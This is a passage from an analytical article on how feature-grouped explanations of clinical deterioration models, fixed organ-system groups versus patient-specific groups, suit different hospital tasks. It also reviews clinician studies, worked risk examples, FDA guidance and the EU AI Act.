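Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation for a model similar to eCARTv5. The participants were 39 nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine, and each reviewed five synthetic patients. For every patient, they saw an attribution explanation, which scores individual features at particular times, and two others:

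- A counterfactual explanation finds a small set of features that would bring the patient below the 95th percentile of risk if their values changed. In one example these were heart rate, respiratory rate, systolic blood pressure and delivered oxygen.
- A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the patient above that threshold, whatever happens to the other features. For the same example, the rule combined lactate, delivered oxygen, respiratory rate and heart rate.

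The first three rows of the table show average agreement on a scale from −2 to 2. The last row shows how many features participants moved in their own list of the five most important ones after seeing the explanation.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
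| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution did best on every measure, although the differences were small. When participants rated each type again at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

The counterfactuals and rules are the closest these studies come to instance-wise groups, because each one picks out a set of features that matter together for one patient. Participants may have preferred the attribution display partly because it contained more information, so their preference is not clear evidence that clinicians prefer single-feature scores to patient-specific sets. The attribution display showed its own top five features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, for an average of 5.6 features, while the other two formats averaged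 3.8. Neither of those formats gave a set of features a score, whereas iSHAP does.

When asked about explanation length, 30 of the 39 participants wanted only the few most important features and their scores. This supports short explanations, but a short display can either combine features or leave some out, and these answers don't show which approach participants preferred. Eighteen participants wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

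The study did not test whether explanations lead to correct decisions. All five patients were at high risk and the model correctly predicted this, so participants had no false alarms to reject. The changes in participants' lists show that explanations influenced their thinking, but the new lists could have been better or worse than the old ones. Brown and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to poorer decisions when the prediction is wrong.

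### When explanations of the same alert conflict

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, just as different grouping methods can give different groups. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They showed these clinicians a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead, along with the three main reasons for each alert according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top reason was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's existing alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign at all. For another patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

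The disagreement didn't worry the participants much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and several pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same clinical decision. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. But three warned that ambiguous reasons could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said information out of context might make them less certain.

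The alerts in both scenarios were correct, which limits what we can learn from the interviews. At the bedside, a clinician doesn't yet know whether an alert is correct, and a misleading explanation could do the most damage when the alert is wrong. Rahman and colleagues suggest that future research examine plausible predictions that conflict with what clinicians expect.

Twelve of the 14 participants also said or implied that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own reasoning. This is sensible if the explanation is faithful, because they may then notice a flawed model. But an unfaithful explanation could show a familiar-looking group such as "breathing problems" and lead them to trust the tool even though the model relied on something else.

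If clinicians accept two different lists of reasons for one alert, they may also not object when instance-wise grouping gives a patient different groups after the software runs again. A hospital therefore couldn't assume that its groups are stable because no one complains, and would have to measure their stability.

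## Which kind of grouping suits which clinical task?

Since no published trial seems to have compared the two kinds of grouping, a hospital has to choose based on what each user needs to decide. Fixed groups are the better default for most clinical tasks, mainly because clinicians repeatedly compare readings, but patient-specific groups are more useful for finding what fixed groups hide.

| Task | What the user has to decide | Better starting point |
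|---|---|---|
| Reading one alert | Whether to see the patient now, and what to check first | Fixed groups, with large interactions listed separately |
| Following a patient over hours | Whether the patient is getting worse, and in what way | Fixed groups |
| Comparing patients | Who needs which staff or equipment first | Fixed groups |
| Auditing a model | Whether to switch it on, and later whether to keep it on | Fixed groups for the overview, patient-specific groups to look for faults |
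| Checking subgroups | Whether the model is safe for each kind of patient | Fixed groups, then one grouping per subgroup if interactions differ |
| Looking for disease subtypes | Which patterns deserve a proper study | Patient-specific groups |

### One alert, two displays

Suppose that at 14:00 a model gives a ward patient a 31% risk of deteriorating, against an average of 4%. Five measurements account for the extra 27 percentage points. On their own, respiratory rate adds 5 points, delivered oxygen 4, low systolic pressure 3, heart rate 2 and creatinine 1. The interaction between low pressure and high creatinine adds another 6.2 points, and the interaction between low pressure and high respiratory rate adds 5.8.

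One display groups the features into three organ systems and scores them with groupShapley. The other uses iSHAP with $\lambda = 25$ ($5^2$) because the hospital wants to see interactions of at least 5 points. At 15:00 the respiratory rate has risen from 24 to 25 breaths a minute, and nothing else has changed. Respiratory rate now adds 5.4 points on its own and 6.4 in combination with low pressure, so the risk is 32%.

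| | 14:00 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed groups** | | |
| Breathing (respiratory rate, delivered oxygen) | 11.9 | 12.6 |
| Circulation (systolic pressure, heart rate) | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| Kidneys (creatinine) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| **Patient-specific groups** | | |
| Systolic pressure with creatinine | 13.1 | – |
| Respiratory rate with systolic pressure | – | 17.9 |
| Respiratory rate | 7.9 | – |
| Creatinine | – | 4.1 |
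| Delivered oxygen | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Heart rate | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At 14:00, the risk alone is mostly enough to decide whether a doctor should come. The fixed display works well for deciding what to check first, because it points to breathing and circulation, which every doctor knows how to examine. But it makes the kidneys look like a small, separate matter, even though in this model low blood pressure adds much more risk when creatinine is high.

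The patient-specific display shows that connection in its top line, which might remind the doctor to check urine output. But "systolic pressure with creatinine" looks like a diagnosis, such as kidney injury from poor blood flow, when the model has only learned that the two values together go with higher risk. The display also leaves out the interaction between pressure and breathing, which is almost as large.

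A reasonable compromise is to show the organ systems and list any large interactions between them underneath. Here that would add two lines, of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The display would have to make clear that the group scores already include these points.

### The same patient an hour later

By 15:00, the patient and the fixed scores have barely changed, but one extra breath a minute has changed the patient-specific display a lot. Its top line has a new name and a higher score, and creatinine is now a separate, minor entry. A clinician could easily conclude that the kidney problem had eased and a breathing problem had taken over. They might then cancel a kidney test or tell the next shift that the cause had changed.

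The groups switched because two pairings were nearly tied on the objective that iSHAP minimizes. At 14:00, pairing pressure with creatinine left out an interaction of 5.8 points, for a total of $5.8^2 + 25 = 58.6$, while pairing pressure with respiratory rate would have given 63.4. At 15:00, the totals were 66.0 and 63.4, respectively. Grouping all three features would have given 75 both times.

Software could avoid most such switches by keeping the previous groups unless new ones are clearly better. At 15:00 the old pairing was only about 4% worse, and keeping it would have given scores of 13.4 for the pair and 8.6 for respiratory rate, close to the earlier 13.1 and 7.9. A smaller $\lambda$, such as 16, would also have avoided the switch by grouping all three features at both times. But some patients will be close to any cut-off, so the display should also mark a change of groups as a change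 in the explanation, not in the patient.

Fixed groups, by contrast, can hide a real change. If blood pressure's interaction with creatinine grew by 2 points and its interaction with breathing shrank by 2, the circulation score would stay the same. The kidney score would rise by 1 point and the breathing score fall by 1, small changes that a busy clinician might well ignore.

### What two hospital systems display

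*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* describes AICare, a system that the Chinese hospitals in its study use daily. AICare predicts one-year mortality for people on long-term dialysis and the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. Its interface sorts features into fixed categories, such as "blood routine", and shows each feature's value and its importance as a percentage. A graph shows the patient's risk at every visit, with larger markers for features that mattered more at that visit. Clicking on a feature adds its history to the graph.

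This is close to a global grouping with patient-specific scores, and it suits long-term follow-up because the categories stay the same while the importances change. Clinicians had told the developers that a single risk score lacked "narrative context". However, the published description gives percentages for features but no category totals, so the categories organise the list without shortening it. Importance also runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot show that a feature lowered the risk.

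*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends insulin doses, which Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai introduced in December 2022. Clinicians can click on a recommendation to see its ten most important reasons. The method scores pairs of features as well as single ones, so a reason can be a pair, such as a recent dose and the blood glucose level that followed it. These pairs are the closest thing to patient-specific groups in either system, although the same feature can appear in several pairs.

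He et al. also forced the explanations to agree with medical knowledge, which makes them easier to accept but less useful for finding faults. In one case, staff had cut a patient's pre-lunch dose from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination was a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained explanation, it was a reason to raise the dose. The constraint changed only the explanation, not the model that sets the dose. If the model really had responded to the combination in the wrong way, the constrained explanation hid a fault that the original had shown.

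Eight clinicians then tested the tool on 40 past cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommended dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and the clinicians had already seen the same cases in the earlier rounds. In a further test on ten cases, pairing the same recommended doses with deliberately wrong explanations weakened the tool's benefit and sometimes reversed it, especially for junior doctors.

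### Comparing patients

A charge nurse who has one respiratory therapist and two patients, each with a predicted risk of 31%, needs to know whose risk comes mainly from breathing. With fixed groups, the nurse can compare the patients' breathing scores directly, because both scores cover the same measurements.

Patient-specific groups could make similar patients look misleadingly different. If the two columns of the table came from two patients instead of one, the patients would seem to have different problems, although they differ by only one breath a minute. Subtracting 13.1 from 17.9 would also be meaningless, because the two groups share only one feature.

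With fixed groups, the corresponding error is to assume that patients with equal scores would respond equally to a change. Patients P and Q show that this assumption can be false. The error matters less when sending a therapist than when choosing a treatment.

### Auditing a model

Before a hospital starts using a model, it has to decide whether the model relies on sensible information. Fixed groups give a committee a readable overview. Suppose a group of nursing records supplies 30% of the average contribution and includes how often staff measured the patient's vital signs. Staff measure more often when they are already worried, so the model's predictions may reflect that concern instead of giving an early warning. The committee could then ask how well the model performs without those features.

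The global overview can miss faults in how the model combines features. In the COVID-19 example, a patient-specific group drew attention to a model that treated hypertension as favourable at age 55. An auditor could examine such groups in a sample of false alarms and missed cases. But relying on them alone would be a mistake, because a striking example doesn't show how common the fault is.

After deployment, the hospital has to notice when the model starts to behave differently. Monthly averages for fixed groups are good for this. If the average size of the breathing score fell from 6 points to 3 just after the hospital changed how staff record oxygen, the oxygen data feed would be the first thing to check.

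Counting how often features share a patient-specific group is much less reliable. If every patient resembled the one in the example, a 0.6-point increase in a different interaction would reduce the share of patients with pressure and creatinine in the same group from 100% to 0%. Tracking the average size of each interaction would avoid these jumps and still reveal changes that fixed groups hide.

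### Checking patient subgroups

When a hospital checks a model across patient subgroups, it decides whether to use the model for everyone, adjust it for some patients or exclude them. It first compares predicted risks with actual outcomes in each subgroup, which requires no feature grouping. If the model overestimates risk by 8 points among dialysis patients, global feature groups, which are the same for every patient, can help locate the problem. If the kidney group's contribution to predicted risk averages 9 points higher in these patients than in others, that would suggest the model overestimates the risk from high creatinine, which is common in people on dialysis even when they are stable.

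Group scores can be equal even when the interactions differ, as with patients P and Q. The hospital could then give each subgroup its own fixed grouping, if it has enough patients to tell a real difference from noise.

Noise is a bigger problem with patient-specific groups. Suppose two features share a group in 18 of 40 patients (45%) in one subgroup and 12 of 40 (30%) in another. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six, so an auditor who checked thousands of pairs of features would find many such gaps.

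### Looking for disease subtypes

A researcher looking for subtypes has to decide which patterns are worth testing in a new study. A false lead wastes time but doesn't directly affect anyone's care, so it makes sense to use a method that finds more possible patterns. Patient-specific groups could separate types of patient that look identical under fixed groups.

A researcher who defines disease subtypes from feature groups risks mistaking a feature of the model for a feature of the disease. If the subtypes were based on the top group in the table, the patient would have changed subtype within an hour. A real subtype should persist over a suitable period and appear in another hospital's data. Patients with different subtypes should also differ in something that wasn't used to define the subtypes, such as response to a drug. Even a perfect account of the model would describe only how it predicts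 deterioration, and the model could treat two diseases with the same warning signs identically.

### What each kind costs

Expert-defined groups need no training data. The group Interpreter and FlexGPC need enough patient data to train their networks, which need retraining when the data change. iSHAP and groupShapley need only a sample of patient records.

Fixed groups also keep computation predictable. With six groups, groupShapley needs the model's expected output for 64 combinations of groups. Using 100 sample records for each combination would take 6,400 model runs per patient. For a hospital that scores 400 patients an hour, that is about 2.6 million runs an hour, which a fast model can handle. With iSHAP, the number of groups varies between patients. If iSHAP left eCARTv5's 97 features in 60 groups, exact Shapley values would require about $10^{18}$ combinations, so the software would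 have to approximate them, with some random error. The group Interpreter needs only one pass through its networks for each patient.

Global and instance-wise grouping probably differ most in how they can be validated. A committee can approve three global organ-system groups in one meeting and print them in the user manual. Instance-wise groups can change from patient to patient, and even the five measurements in the example have 52 possible partitions, so nobody knows in advance which one will appear. The committee would have to validate the grouping method itself by testing its recovery and stability, and repeat those tests after every model update.

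Fixed groups also take less effort to read over time. Staff learn them once and can then look straight at the numbers. With patient-specific groups, they have to read the names every time, and the most important change may be in the names.

### What neither display says about treatment

A group's score does not measure how far the predicted risk would fall if its features returned to normal. At 14:00, replacing the low systolic pressure with an average value would remove its separate effect (3 points) and both interactions (6.2 and 5.8 points), lowering the predicted risk by 15 points. The fixed circulation group scores only 11.0 and the patient-specific pair only 13.1, even though each contains systolic pressure and another feature.

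A display could add the 15-point figure, but the figure would still describe only the prediction. Delivered oxygen adds 4 points in the example because sicker patients tend to receive more of it. Turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk and could kill the patient. A drug that raises blood pressure might improve the reading without treating the infection that lowered it.

Patient-specific groups may make this mistake more tempting, because a named combination with a large score looks like a target for treatment. However the features are grouped, finding out whether a change would help requires a randomised trial or an analysis of past patients that accounts for why only some received the treatment.

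### What US guidance asks for

The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's judgement without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

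For that last criterion, the guidance recommends that the software or its labelling cover:

- its purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it requires, and why they are relevant
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including any subgroups in which its performance is untested or highly variable
- relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values

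The guidance doesn't mention feature groups, but two passages are relevant to them. One recommends putting the most relevant information first and offering more detail as needed, to avoid information overload. In the other, a tool for follow-up after mammograms fails the criterion, partly because doctors can't see the "key variables" behind its recommendations. A fixed group that users can expand to see its features would seem to fit both passages. A score for "kidneys" alone might not, because it doesn't identify the inputs. Patient-specific groups could also reveal key variables, but the guidance calls for information whose meaning the user can understand, and an unfamiliar combination of features may be harder to understand.

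Better explanations would not exempt a typical deterioration alert from regulation as a medical device. The FDA says that software is a device if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration, partly because the decision is too urgent for independent review. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation for the agency, contrasts two tools that predict cardiovascular events from the same data. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for the tool that predicts future events in general, but it does for the tool that predicts events within 24 hours. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't set out what devices must disclose.

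### What EU law asks for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

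The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Medical devices come under the Act's other list, Annex I, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A deterioration alert that is high-risk only as a medical device therefore seems to fall outside Article 86. Annex III does cover some hospital software. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis.

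It is less clear whether the right already applies. A recent amendment delayed the rules for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027, and those for medical devices until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Provisions that were not delayed have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This suggests the right is already in force, but Article 86 depends on the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, which are in the delayed sections.

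Article 86 does not mention features or groups, so a hospital that had to explain a triage decision could use either kind of grouping. "Your breathing measurements raised your priority" would probably mean more to a patient than a list of scores. But the explanation must cover the decision as well as the model's output. If a nurse moved the patient down the queue after an examination, no grouping of the model's features would include the nurse's reason.
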